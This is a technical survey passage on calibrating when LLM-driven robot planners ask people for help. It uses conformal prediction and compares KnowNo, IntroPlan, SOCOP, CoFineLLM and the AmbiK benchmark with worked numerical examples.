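Suppose the planner omits the safe action in 200 of 1,000 tasks, and ε is 0.10. Without a "none of these" option, those 200 tasks have no correct label. During calibration, the developers can leave them out, mark the closest listed action as correct, or record a confidence of zero for the missing action. The table assumes that misses are spread evenly over the tasks a method can cover.

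| Method | Reported coverage | Sets with the safe action | Sets that correctly include "none" | Sets with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "None" option | 90% | 720 | 180 | 100 |
| No "none", tasks left out | 90% | 720 | – | 280 |
| No "none", closest action marked correct | 90% | 720 | – | 280 |
| No "none", confidence of zero | 80% | 800 | – | 200 |

Reported coverage is 90 percent for each of the first three methods, although only 72 percent of their sets contain the safe action. The methods differ in the other 200 tasks. With a "none" option, the robot has a reason to ask for help in 180 of them. Without it, every set for those tasks contains only wrong actions, and the robot carries out the action if there is just one.

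In the last row, a fifth of the calibration tasks have the highest possible nonconformity score. The threshold therefore drops to zero, so every listed option passes and the robot always asks. The set still lacks the safe action in 20 percent of tasks, and no threshold can change that. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes the same limit for methods that sample answers, which can reach a coverage target only if that target is below the share of calibration cases in which the correct answer appears.

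The even split in the first row is also an assumption. Coverage of 90 percent allows 100 misses, and all of them could fall among the 200 tasks with no safe action listed. The robot would then fail to detect that a safe action is missing in half of those tasks. The separate threshold for unlisted actions, described earlier, would prevent this.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, use a similar label, "Everything Else", for open-ended questions. A set that includes this label always covers the right answer but is almost useless, so their method includes it as rarely as possible. They judge when it is needed by estimating the chance that the right answer is one the model has not yet given. The estimate is the number of distinct answers that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of samples. For example, if a planner writes ten plans, and five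 heat the plastic bowl, three heat the metal bowl and the other two each differ from every other plan, the estimate is 2/10, or 20 percent.

This estimate depends on how varied the planner's answers are, not on whether they are right. If all ten plans heat the metal bowl, the estimate is zero even when the person wants the plastic one. Calibration still maintains average coverage, because such a task receives the highest possible nonconformity score. But if more than a fraction ε of the calibration tasks are like this, every prediction set includes "Everything Else".

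### Sampling until an acceptable answer appears

A planner that leaves out the right action at first may produce it on a later try. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) calibrate when to stop sampling. Their method samples answers from a language model one at a time and discards any that the model rates as unlikely or that closely resemble one already kept. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set of kept answers passes a threshold, or after a maximum number of samples (20 in their experiments).

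The method has three thresholds to set: one for quality, one for similarity and one for stopping. The researchers try many combinations on calibration tasks and count how often the final collection contains no acceptable answer. A combination passes if so few failures would be unlikely with a true failure rate above ε. With 400 tasks, ε = 0.10 and a 5 percent risk of passing a bad combination, a combination tested on its own may fail on at most 29 tasks. Testing several combinations requires a correction. From those that pass, the researchers choose one that gives small collections and wastes few samples. For at least 95 percent of calibration sets, the result then satisfies

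P(the collection contains at least one acceptable answer) ≥ 1 − ε.

Drawing more samples helps only if the planner sometimes writes an acceptable action. In a simplified case, each sample is acceptable with a known probability p, independently of the others. The program then needs log ε / log(1 − p) samples, rounded up, to keep the chance that none is acceptable at or below ε. For p = 0.3 and ε = 0.10, that is seven samples. If p is instead 0.3 in 80 percent of tasks and zero in the rest, seven samples fail in about 27 percent of tasks, and even unlimited sampling fails in 20 percent.

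Quach and colleagues discuss this condition. An acceptable answer must exist, and the model must produce one within a practical number of samples in at least 1 − ε of tasks. Otherwise the calibration finds no valid combination and returns nothing, so the makers learn that their target is out of reach. A robot calibrated on "closest action" labels would instead appear to meet the target. Quach and colleagues also require independent prompts, which excludes conversations in which each prompt depends on the last. For a robot that takes several steps, the makers would have to calibrate on whole episodes.

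*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* calls it unrealistic to assume that the right answer will be among the samples. Noorani and colleagues tested how often this assumption fails by adding an "Everything Else" label to Quach and colleagues' method. On school arithmetic problems, with a coverage target of 95 percent and the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B, 70 percent of that method's sets needed the label, compared with 16 percent for Noorani and colleagues' own method with the same average number of samples. On questions about dates, with a target of 70 percent and a different model, the figures were 32 and 25 percent. Quach and colleagues did not design their method for this label, and the label would be needed less often with stronger models.

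The guarantee also depends on what the researchers count as acceptable. Quach and colleagues checked answers automatically. A trivia answer had to match a reference answer exactly, and a news summary had to overlap enough with one written by a person. They prove that the guarantee also holds for what people would accept, provided the check never accepts an answer that a person would reject. A robot's makers could use a similarly strict check, but it would require more samples and produce larger sets. If the check is too lenient, answers that people would reject can satisfy the guarantee.

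### Five meanings of "correct"

Two instructions show how much the definition of a correct label matters. The first is "bring me a soda", said when a Coke and a Sprite are on the counter. The second is "put the metal bowl in the microwave", which is unambiguous but dangerous. The table shows what the prediction set must contain in each case to count as covering the task.

| Definition of correct | "Bring me a soda" | "Put the metal bowl in the microwave" |
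|---|---|---|
| One correct option | the drink the labeller chose | whatever the labeller chose, such as obeying or refusing |
| At least one acceptable option | the Coke or the Sprite | heating the metal bowl, if the labeller accepts obedience |
| All acceptable options | the Coke and the Sprite | heating the metal bowl, on the same condition, and any acceptable alternative |
| The user's private intent | the drink this person wants | heating the metal bowl |
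| A safe action | either drink, or a glass of water | any action that keeps metal out of the microwave |

With a single correct label, coverage depends on an arbitrary choice. If the labeller marked the Coke, a set containing only the Sprite counts as a miss, although either drink would do. Accepting several options avoids this, but the makers still have to decide whether the set needs one of them or all of them. The nonconformity scores are

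- at least one: 1 − the highest confidence among the acceptable options;
- all: 1 − the lowest confidence among the acceptable options.

If the planner gives the Coke a probability of 0.60 and the Sprite 0.35, their scores are 0.40 and 0.65. With a threshold of 0.50, the set contains only the Coke, so the robot brings it without asking. This set is correct under the "at least one" definition but a miss under the "all" definition. Calibrating with the "all" definition would raise the threshold until most sets held both drinks and the robot asked.

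Neither definition refers to the drink this person wants. A guarantee about private intent does, but it needs calibration data from people who have revealed what they meant. It also offers no protection in the microwave example, because the person wants the metal bowl heated. A robot that covers that intent more reliably will also include the dangerous action in its sets more reliably. Labels that mark safe actions would count water as correct even when the person wanted soda, because bringing water is not unsafe. They also need a boundary between safe and unsafe, such as the force thresholds in BOKBO, the gate for robot actions mentioned earlier.

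One experiment can use several definitions of a correct option. Ren and colleagues drew their office-kitchen instructions equally often from seven types. For some types, either of two drinks counted as correct, while for others only the drawer that a script had picked as the person's private intent did. Potentially unsafe requests were one of the seven types, about 14 percent of the tasks, so a robot could have missed the correct option in all of them and still met the overall 85 percent target.

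### Choosing among predicted outcomes

The options need not be plans. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, as mentioned earlier, they describe what the robot's own motions would do. The method, which Jessie Yuan, Yilin Wu and Andrea Bajcsy call Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering, works as follows:

1. The controller, a neural network trained on human demonstrations, proposes ten motions for the next phase of the task, such as grasping a cup or placing it in a bin.
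2. A world model, a network that predicts future camera images, predicts the outcome of each motion. The controller plans only a short stretch of movement at a time, so the program feeds each predicted image back to it until the phase is complete.
3. A Gemini 3 Flash model describes each predicted outcome in words, for example "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The program merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds "none of the above".
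4. A second vision-language model, the verifier, gives each description a confidence score. Those that pass the calibrated threshold form the prediction set.
5. If the set contains one motion and nothing else, the robot carries it out. If it has several members, the robot asks a question, adds the answer to the instruction and scores the options again. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over the controls.

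The researchers use the person's corrections to train a small additional network that adjusts the controller's movements. The adjusted controller proposes different motions, so they recalibrate the verifier.

The method uses the "all acceptable options" definition, so that the robot asks about two suitable bins instead of guessing. A calibration task's nonconformity score is 1 minus the lowest confidence the verifier gave to any acceptable option in any phase. When two options are acceptable, at least one must have a confidence of 0.5 or less, so every ambiguous task scores at least 0.5. In the experiments, half of the calibration tasks were ambiguous, and nearly all of those scored between 0.5 and 0.7. This put the threshold for all tasks between 0.3 and 0.5.

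Such a threshold separates clear tasks from ambiguous ones only if the verifier divides its confidence sensibly. Yuan and colleagues found that it was overconfident when they asked it to score the options directly. They therefore have it list what the person might mean, estimate the probability of each intent, and score the options separately for each one:

confidence(option) = Σ over intents of P(option | intent) × P(intent | instruction).

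Suppose a person asks the robot to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten motions the controller proposes put it in the right-hand hole. A direct score would strongly favour that hole. With the new score, the verifier might assign a probability of 0.7 to the person being right-handed and 0.3 to their being left-handed (invented figures). None of the motions suits a left-handed person, so the 0.3 goes to "none of the above", which covers actions the controller failed to propose. At a threshold of 0.3, both options pass and the robot asks.

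The verifier writes these probabilities out as numbers. The researchers also tried the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters, which KnowNo uses, but these were often biased towards particular options and gave worse results. Having the verifier reason step by step before scoring did not solve the problem either, because it often identified ambiguity where there was none, which led to questions on nearly every task.

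### Results with 80 calibration tasks

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* used 80 tasks for calibration and 40 for testing, with a coverage target of 85 percent. Half of the instructions in each set were clear, such as "please place the cup in the left bin", and half were ambiguous, such as "just put the cup away". A real robot arm put a cup in one of two bins or a table leg in one of two holes, and a simulated arm placed a nut on a peg. The paper reports that conformal prediction with the intent-based score reached the target while asking fewer unnecessary questions than the alternatives.

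These tests are small. With 40 tasks, measured coverage typically varies by about 6 points by chance, and calibrating on only 80 tasks adds about 4 points of variation. The real robot's test instructions came from the same list as its calibration instructions, so the results don't show how well the method handles new wording.

On the real robot, all ten motions the controller proposed failed to achieve the requested placement in 10 of the 40 clear calibration tasks and 5 of the 20 clear test tasks. In simulation, this happened in 9 of 40 and 5 of 20. "None of the above" was therefore the correct label for about a quarter of the clear instructions in the placing phase.

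The table gives success rates for the real robot, each based on 20 trials. The uncalibrated verifier is an earlier system called Forewarn, which always follows its top choice.

| System | Cup, clear | Cup, ambiguous | Table leg, clear | Table leg, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Uncalibrated verifier | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Calibrated verifier with questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
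| The same after retraining | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

Calibration and questions helped most with ambiguous instructions. After retraining, the cup task averaged 85 percent, the table leg 72.5 percent, and the simulated nut 67.5 percent. These rates do not directly test the guarantee, under which a justified request for retraining is also a correct response. Including such requests, the robot responded correctly in 90 percent of the cup trials before retraining.

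To compare how much work the methods gave people, the researchers measured the share of time steps on which a person intervened.

| Task | Policy steering | Person decides when to intervene | Robot asks when its controllers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Table leg | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated nut | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Policy steering had the lowest rate on every task, but the measure favours it by counting a clarifying question as a single time step, however long the person takes to answer. The method in the middle column also requires someone to watch the robot throughout, which the measure doesn't count.

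### When the description is wrong

The theorem in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* guarantees that the prediction set contains all the acceptable options with probability at least 1 − ε. Yuan and colleagues state as a limitation that this assumes the world model's predictions match the real outcomes and the descriptions of what the motions will do are correct and complete.

If the descriptions are unfaithful, the ranking argument can still hold, provided that the same kinds of error occur in calibration and in use. In at least 1 − ε of tasks, the set then contains every description that the labeller marked as correct. But this guarantee applies only to the descriptions, which may not match what the robot does. For example, the world model might predict that a cup will land upright in the left bin when the real motion would drop it on the rim. The description fits the instruction, so the labeller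 marks it as correct. If the set contains only that description, the task counts as covered even though the robot drops the cup.

False descriptions therefore weaken the guarantee about real outcomes, just as a faulty description of the scene does in KnowNo. With ε = 0.15 and a false description of the chosen motion in 10 percent of tasks, the guaranteed rate of right responses for a single decision falls from 85 to 75 percent. The theorem does not limit the share of false descriptions. The researchers attribute the lower success rates for the table leg and the nut to the world model's difficulty simulating precise contact, which suggests that this share was not negligible.

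Labelling motions by their real outcomes could close this gap, because the threshold would then allow for prediction errors. But this would require running every proposed motion and resetting the scene each time. With 80 tasks, two phases per task and ten motions per phase, that means 1,600 runs. The published procedure runs only one correct motion in each phase.

Rewriting the instruction after a question creates another gap in the guarantee. In KnowNo, the person picks directly from the prediction set, so a correct option in the set remains available. Here, the verifier scores the options again under the new instruction and could return a set containing only a wrong option. The rewritten instructions probably resemble the clear ones used in calibration, but the theorem doesn't establish that the two are exchangeable.

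A description can also be true but incomplete. For the cup task, the Gemini model receives the predicted final state and a prompt to say in one sentence whether the placement succeeded and in which bin. A motion that knocks over a glass on the way to the correct bin would get the same description as a careful one. The program would merge the two into a single option, and a labeller who saw only the text would mark it as correct.

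## How often the agent asks, and why the score decides it

Calibration controls how often the prediction sets contain the correct label, but how often the robot asks for help depends on how well its confidence scores separate correct options from wrong ones. Two robots with the same coverage can therefore ask for help at very different rates.

### Two planners with equal coverage

Suppose two planners, both calibrated at ε = 0.10 with plenty of data, each list five options per task. The first planner's scores are informative. In 700 of 1,000 tasks, it gives the correct option a score of 0.95. In 200 ambiguous tasks, it gives the two plausible readings 0.55 and 0.40, and the person could mean either. In the other 100, it gives a wrong option 0.90 and the correct one a score near 0. The resulting threshold is 0.40.

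The second planner gives every option a random number between 0 and 1. Its threshold is 0.10, so each option has a 90 percent chance of passing, whether or not it is correct.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Informative scores | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sets with the correct option | 900 | 900 |
| Average set size | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Tasks with a question | 200 | more than 999 |
| Wrong actions without a question | 100 | fewer than 1 |
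| Halts by the person | 0 | about 100 |

With a perfect helper and a perfect controller, both robots complete 900 tasks, but the second leaves nearly every decision to the person. When the second robot's set lacks the correct option, the person notices and halts it. The first robot carries out a wrong option whenever that is the only one in its set. At a fixed coverage, a lower help rate can therefore come with more unassisted errors, so a fair comparison of two scores needs both the help rate and the unassisted error rate.

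### Set size and the chance of a question

Ren and colleagues show that KnowNo's sets have the smallest possible average size if its scores are true conditional probabilities. Adding an option to a set raises its size by one and coverage by that option's probability. The average set that reaches 90 percent coverage is therefore smallest when it is built from the most likely options across all tasks, and a single threshold selects those options.

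Questions have a different cost structure. The first option in a set costs nothing, the second triggers a question, and any further options are free. Suppose half of all tasks have two plausible options with true probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and the other half have five, with 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.09. Two rules reach exactly 90 percent coverage:

| Rule | Two-option tasks | Five-option tasks | Average set size | Tasks with a question |
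|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sets | both options | top three | 2.5 | 100% |
| Fewest questions | top option | all five | 3.0 | 50% |

The first rule produces smaller sets, but the robot always asks for help, twice as often as under the second rule. Every miss under the first rule therefore ends in a halt. Under the second rule, every miss is a set containing a single, wrong option, which happens in 10 percent of all tasks.

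Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, propose a score that balances the two aims. Their method, SOCOP, starts from the problem of minimising

P(set has more than one option) + λ × average set size

at the required coverage, where λ is a weight the user chooses. For a single task, let η be the value placed on each unit of coverage. The net cost of listing the k likeliest options is then

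(1 if k > 1, otherwise 0) + λk − η × (total probability of those k options).

As η rises, the best k grows or stays the same. An option's nonconformity score is the lowest η at which the best set includes it. The rest of the method is ordinary split conformal prediction, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and the two bowls from earlier have confidences of 0.55 and 0.38. Adding the second bowl brings a penalty of 1 for the question and 0.5 for the extra option, and it raises coverage by 0.38, so its score is 1.5/0.38, or about 3.9. In another task, the top option also has a confidence of 0.55, but the other four have 0.12, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.11. Adding all four at once gives the lowest score, 3/0.45, or about 6.7. If q is 5, the robot asks about the bowls and acts alone on the other task.

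When λ is very large, SOCOP gives the same sets as KnowNo's score. When λ is zero, every set contains either the top option alone or all the options. Wang and colleagues compared these scores on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, using the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned to the answer letters. All three rows have 95 percent coverage.

| Score | Average set size | Sets with more than one answer |
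|---|---|---|
| KnowNo's score | 2.43 | 67.5% |
| SOCOP | 2.48 | 58.7% |
| SOCOP with λ = 0 | 2.63 | 54.4% |

The model and its probabilities are the same in every row, so the drop of nearly nine points comes from the score alone. Setting λ to zero does little harm here because even a full list has only four answers. With 1,000 image labels and one of the classifiers tested, the same setting gave sets averaging 249 labels. A planner with five options is closer in size to the exam than to the image task.

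Under the λ = 0 rule, every miss falls in a set with one answer, because a full list always contains the right one. These sets make up 45.6 percent of the total, so a 5 percent overall miss rate means about 11 percent of them are wrong. A robot would act on each of those wrong answers without asking for help. Choosing λ requires separate labelled data, 4,000 questions in this test. The experiments covered images and exam questions but no robot planners.

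### Over-asking, over-stepping and IntroPlan

A better formula can do only so much with poor probabilities. Liang and colleagues try to improve the probabilities themselves, by having the planner reason about the ambiguity before it scores its options. Their method, IntroPlan, works as follows:

1. For each of 400 training tasks, the language model lists candidate options. A person supplies the valid ones, and the model writes an explanation of why they are valid.
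2. The program stores each explanation under a numerical representation of its instruction's text.
3. For a new task, the program retrieves the three stored tasks with the most similar instructions and puts them in the prompt.
4. The model lists options for the new task and explains which are valid.
5. In the uncalibrated version, the model then names the valid options directly. In the calibrated version, the program takes the model's letter probabilities and applies a conformal threshold, as in KnowNo.

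The researchers also introduced finer measures than success and help rates. A robot that hears "bring the soda" and offers Coke, Sprite and an apple has covered the right answer and was right to ask, but its question is bad. The main measures are:

- over-asking: the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot asks;
- over-stepping: among the tasks on which the robot is certain, the share in which its choice is wrong or overconfident;
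- exact sets: the share of sets that hold all the valid options and nothing else.

The table gives the GPT-4 Turbo results on the 200 hazardous household tasks mentioned earlier, again with 400 calibration tasks and an 85 percent target for the calibrated methods. Retrieval-Q-CoT also retrieves stored explanations, but the model wrote them without being given the valid options.

| Method | Success | Help | Over-asking | Over-stepping | Exact sets |
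|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| IntroPlan, calibrated | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| IntroPlan, uncalibrated | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% |
| Prompt Set | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% | 73.5% |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT, uncalibrated | 88.0% | 65.0% | 2.6% | 26.1% | 81.5% |

The first two rows show the effect of a better score at the same target. Success rates differ by no more than chance would explain, but the share of unambiguous tasks on which the agent asks for help needlessly drops from about 50 to about 6 percent. With the weaker GPT-3.5, that share drops from 88.5 to 9.0 percent.

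IntroPlan had the advantage of more labelled data, though. Both methods used 400 tasks for calibration, but IntroPlan used another 400 for its stored explanations. A smaller store of 100 to 200 tasks gave satisfactory results in a separate test of the uncalibrated version. Longer prompts also made IntroPlan more expensive. On the original kitchen tasks with GPT-4, the uncalibrated version cost $9.80 to run, compared with $4.80 for KnowNo.

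The over-stepping rate covers only the tasks on which the robot acts alone, so the drop in that rate overstates the improvement. KnowNo acted alone on 22.5 percent of tasks and over-stepped on 35.3 percent of those, while calibrated IntroPlan acted alone on 37 percent and over-stepped on 21.6 percent of those. Both over-stepped on about 8 percent of all tasks, though calibrated IntroPlan asked many fewer needless questions. The robot would have acted unsafely without asking on two tasks with KnowNo, three with calibrated IntroPlan and one with uncalibrated IntroPlan, too few to tell the methods apart.

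Whether a question counts as over-asking also depends on which tasks the researchers label unambiguous. In their data, a request to microwave "the bowl" is unambiguous when one bowl is metal and the other plastic, because only the plastic one is safe. A robot that asks which bowl the person means therefore counts as over-asking, although some owners would welcome the question.

The reported percentages imply inconsistent task counts. One method in the full table over-asks on 1.3 percent of unambiguous tasks, which is possible only if there are at least 75 such tasks. That leaves at most 125 ambiguous tasks out of 200. But uncalibrated IntroPlan asked on 135 tasks with no over-asking, which would require at least 135 ambiguous tasks. The over-asking rates may be based on a different count of tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

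### When the uncalibrated version does better

The uncalibrated version of IntroPlan beat the calibrated one on every measure except the help rate, since it asked for help slightly more often. A low help rate is good only when few tasks need help. Most of these tasks were ambiguous, so asking more was right, and the calibrated version sometimes picked one interpretation when it should have asked.

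One reason for the gap is that the calibrated version is tuned to the success rate the user requested, while the uncalibrated version has no target. The calibrated version's 87.5 percent is close to the 85 percent requested. A fairer comparison would calibrate IntroPlan to 96.5 percent and count the questions. Liang and colleagues varied the target for the calibrated methods, and IntroPlan kept its lead over KnowNo, but they still describe a significant gap between the calibrated and uncalibrated versions.

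The form of the score also affects how often the agent asks. Letter probabilities add up to one, so two equally valid drinks have to share the total, and the model may give nearly all of it to one. A model that writes out the valid options can name both. Liang and colleagues tried to calibrate this kind of judgement by asking the model, for each possible combination of options (31 for five options), whether it was exactly the valid set. The resulting sets were very conservative and less useful than those from single letters.

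The uncalibrated version has no conformal guarantee, but its test results still support a lower bound on its success rate. It failed on seven of 200 tasks. If those tasks were drawn independently from the same source as future ones, and nobody had tuned the method to them, its true success rate would be above about 93 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Any fixed system can get a bound like this from a held-out test, under assumptions much like KnowNo's. Calibration adds a way to choose the success rate in advance, whereas the uncalibrated version has no setting its makers could have used to raise the rate if it had scored 80 percent.

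The calibrated and uncalibrated versions of IntroPlan turn the same reasoning into a set in different ways, and one of them discards much of it, so the contrast between them doesn't show that calibration made the reasoning worse. The uncalibrated version kept its advantage on new kinds of task. On 100 tasks with unseen objects and instructions, it succeeded on 92 percent with GPT-4 Turbo and asked for help on 65 percent, compared with 85 and 61 percent for KnowNo. On 200 unambiguous tasks, it asked for help 1 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for KnowNo.

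### Training the planner to need fewer questions

Makers who can change the model's weights have another option, which is to train it to produce singletons. CoFineLLM, by a different Wang and colleagues from the SOCOP group, recomputes the conformal threshold periodically during fine-tuning and penalises rival actions that pass it. For each training example, the loss is

−log p(correct) + w × [p(correct) ≥ δ] × max(0, p(rival) − δ),

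where δ is the current threshold, p(rival) is the highest probability of any wrong action, and w is a weight, usually 0.1. The bracket is 1 if the correct action passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. (In practice, a smooth curve replaces this jump so that the training algorithm can follow it.)

Suppose δ is 0.20. If the correct action has a probability of 0.60 and the most likely alternative has 0.30, both are in the set, and the penalty is w × 0.10. If the correct action has a probability of only 0.10, there is no penalty, and the first term alone pushes that probability up. The model therefore learns to favor the correct action before it learns to narrow the set. An earlier loss, designed for image classifiers, lacked the first term, and the model learned nothing from it. The untrained model put nearly all its probability on wrong actions, so small changes to its weights barely affected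 which actions were in the set.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma3-1B, a very small model, on 4,000 missions in a simulated grid world. The agent has six possible actions and follows instructions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". Before fine-tuning, it needed help at every step to reach 95 percent coverage. Fine-tuning without the penalty reduced that to 12.7 percent of steps, and adding the penalty reduced it to 9.7 percent. Most of the reduction therefore came from making the planner better at the task.

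The average set size fell only 2.5 percent, from 1.138 to 1.109 options, while the help rate fell 24 percent. When nearly every set holds one or two options, the average size is roughly one plus the help rate, so even a large relative change in the help rate barely changes the average.

The same model, fine-tuned for a target of 95 percent, gave these results at other targets:

| Target | Steps with help, ordinary | Steps with help, CoFineLLM | Missions without a question, ordinary | Missions without a question, CoFineLLM |
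|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

The penalty's benefit almost disappears at 96 percent, so users who want high reliability gain least from it. Even at 95 percent, the agent asks at least one question in half of its missions. Measured coverage was well above the lower targets, for example 97 percent at a target of 85. Ordinary calibration should give coverage close to the target unless many scores tie or the test criteria accept plans that the calibration labels exclude. The help rates therefore don't show how often the agent would ask at exactly 85 percent coverage.

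Wang and colleagues also ran 80 missions in a smaller grid with cars, traffic cones and fire hydrants, without recalibrating. The penalty reduced requests for help from 11.7 to 6.0 percent of steps, and coverage stayed above 95 percent. That coverage was not guaranteed, because the missions came from a different source than the calibration data.

### When the provider hides token probabilities

KnowNo, SOCOP and CoFineLLM all use the probabilities a model assigns to its options. Many commercial providers don't reveal these probabilities, which aren't always the best signal. The intent-based score in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* instead uses probabilities that the model writes out as text. Developers can also sample the model repeatedly and count its answers, or estimate from outside the model how often it is right in similar cases.

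*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar cases to estimate how uncertain a model's answer is. Visual grounding means finding the object that an instruction refers to in a camera image. For each object, the vision-language model outputs only whether that object matches the instruction. The program then searches a labelled collection for cases with similar instructions, images, and fit between text and image, and gives closer cases more weight. From these cases it estimates how common true matches are and how often the model recognises them.

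Suppose 40 percent of the weighted neighbours are true matches, and the model says yes to 90 percent of the matches and 20 percent of the rest. When it says yes to a new object, the estimated chance that it is right is

(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.75.

If there are few neighbours, the estimate is unstable, which indicates that the case is unfamiliar. If there are many but the model often fails on them, the case is of a kind the model is known to handle badly. The program then adjusts these estimates to match observed accuracy and uses them as confidence scores.

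The estimates helped rank correct matches above wrong ones. On one standard test with the model Molmo, they raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking quality, from 69.5 to 80.9. Running the model on five altered copies of the input and checking for agreement gave 82.5 but took several times as much computation. Combining both methods gave 88.3, so the two signals evidently carry different information.

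Zhang and colleagues then simulated a robot that asks people to confirm objects. Their conformal policies found more of the right objects than any alternative at every question budget. One alternative was a version of KnowNo that used the model's stated confidence, because the model gave no usable token probabilities for this task. Stated confidence was hardly better than asking about objects at random, since the model often assigned zero confidence to objects it had wrongly rejected. The test therefore compares two scores, and KnowNo might have done better with token probabilities.

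The coverage guarantee is weaker than conformal prediction normally provides, for two reasons. One of the policies considers only the five top-ranked objects, so it can't find a target ranked sixth or lower. Also, according to the paper, the neighbours, the adjustment and the threshold all come from the same held-out data. The threshold should come from separate examples, which splitting the data again would provide.

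On a real robot, the methods with these estimates picked the wrong object 2 to 9 times in 70 trials, compared with 26 and 28 times for two policies that let GPT-5.1 decide when to ask. These methods used a simple cutoff or a planner that weighed a penalty for asking, so the trials support the score but don't test conformal prediction. A useful score isn't always available. For example, the confidence signals tried for BOKBO's gate failed.

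### A benchmark of paired instructions

Each of these methods did well in its developers' own tests, but *AmbiK*, an independent benchmark by Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), covers none of the improvements. It contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, written with the help of language models and checked by hand. The instructions in each pair differ by a few words, such as "pour it into a ceramic mug" and "pour it into a mug" when the kitchen has several mugs. *AmbiK* tests KnowNo and two related methods, LAP and LofreeCP. LAP multiplies KnowNo's scores by an estimate of whether each action is feasible, and LofreeCP uses repeated samples instead of token probabilities.

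The researchers set a target of 80 percent, calibrated on 100 examples and tested on 800. These are KnowNo's results for unambiguous instructions and for instructions that depend on the person's preferences, for which the robot should always ask. "Intent found" is the share of keywords from the person's intended action that appear in the prediction set.

| Model | Help, unambiguous | Help, preferences | Intent found, unambiguous | Intent found, preferences |
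|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 58% | 56% | 32% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 36% | 17% |

KnowNo either never asked for help or asked about half the time, regardless of ambiguity. LAP asked on at most 9 percent of tasks of any type. With both GPT models, LofreeCP asked slightly more often about unambiguous instructions than about preferences, and with Llama-2-7B it asked on nearly every task. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that token probabilities are probably a poor measure of uncertainty, and observe that the GPT models give their top option a much higher score than the rest.

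Overconfidence alone can't explain why the robot never asked for help and found 6 percent of the intent, because poor scores should make a calibrated robot ask more, as with GPT-3.5's letter bias. On KnowNo's original kitchen tasks, the same researchers got 79 percent success, with the robot asking for help on 85 percent of tasks. These results are close to the target and to what Ren and colleagues got with GPT-3.5.

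The labels may explain the difference. For preference tasks, any plausible object, such as either mug, counts as correct in the calibration data, but only the one the person wanted counts in the test. A planner that confidently names the other mug is therefore correct in calibration, which leads to a very strict threshold, but wrong in the test. This can't fully explain the difference, because the results for unambiguous instructions are also poor. The help rate also counts only sets with more than one option, so an empty set counts as not asking, whereas KnowNo's robot would ask.

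The benchmark also measures how often the set for the ambiguous instruction is larger than the set for its unambiguous twin. In the paper's table, the rate for KnowNo with GPT-3.5 is 27 percent, but in its text, every method except LofreeCP is below 10 percent. Neither figure is consistent with a help rate of zero, because a larger set would need at least two options. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that minimal pairs are hard for these older models than it is evidence of how often KnowNo would ask for help in a real kitchen.

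Its labels separate questions that people want from questions they would find tiresome. Of the ambiguous instructions, 42 percent involve preferences, 42.5 percent common sense and 15.5 percent safety. A robot asked to make a salad should not ask whether to wash the vegetables, because most people would expect them to be washed. The researchers argue that anyone who prefers them unwashed should say so.

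## The person who answers the question

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person picks the correct option whenever the robot shows it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) calls such a person an expert verifier and contrasts them with a random guesser. Real people are somewhere in between. An expert verifier is right exactly as often as the sets of options contain the correct one, whereas a guesser also does worse as the sets get longer.

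### What wrong answers cost

Suppose that when the robot asks and the correct option is in the set, the person picks a different option a fraction h of the time. If H is the help rate, wrong answers spoil at most a fraction H × h of tasks. With an accurate description and a reliable controller, the earlier bound for a task with a single decision becomes

P(task completed) ≥ 1 − ε − H × h.

With ε = 0.15, a help rate of 70 percent and h = 0.05, the guarantee falls from 85 to 81.5 percent. The table gives the guaranteed completion rate for other values, all at ε = 0.15.

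| Person errs on | Robot asks on 20% of tasks | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of questions | 84.8% | 84.3% | 84% |
| 5% of questions | 84% | 81.5% | 80% |
| 20% of questions | 81% | 71% | 65% |

The more often a robot asks for help, the more tasks it fails because of human error. The two planners compared in the previous section, one with informative scores and one with random scores, both completed 900 of 1,000 tasks with a perfect helper. With a helper who errs 5 percent of the time, the first completes 890 and the second about 855. Human error affects long tasks more, because one wrong answer can spoil the whole episode. If a task involves seven questions and the helper's errors are independent, 30 percent of such tasks include at least one wrong answer.

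The makers could try to recover the lost 3.5 points by lowering ε to 0.115. But the prediction sets would then grow and the robot would ask for help more often, which gives the person more chances to make a mistake.

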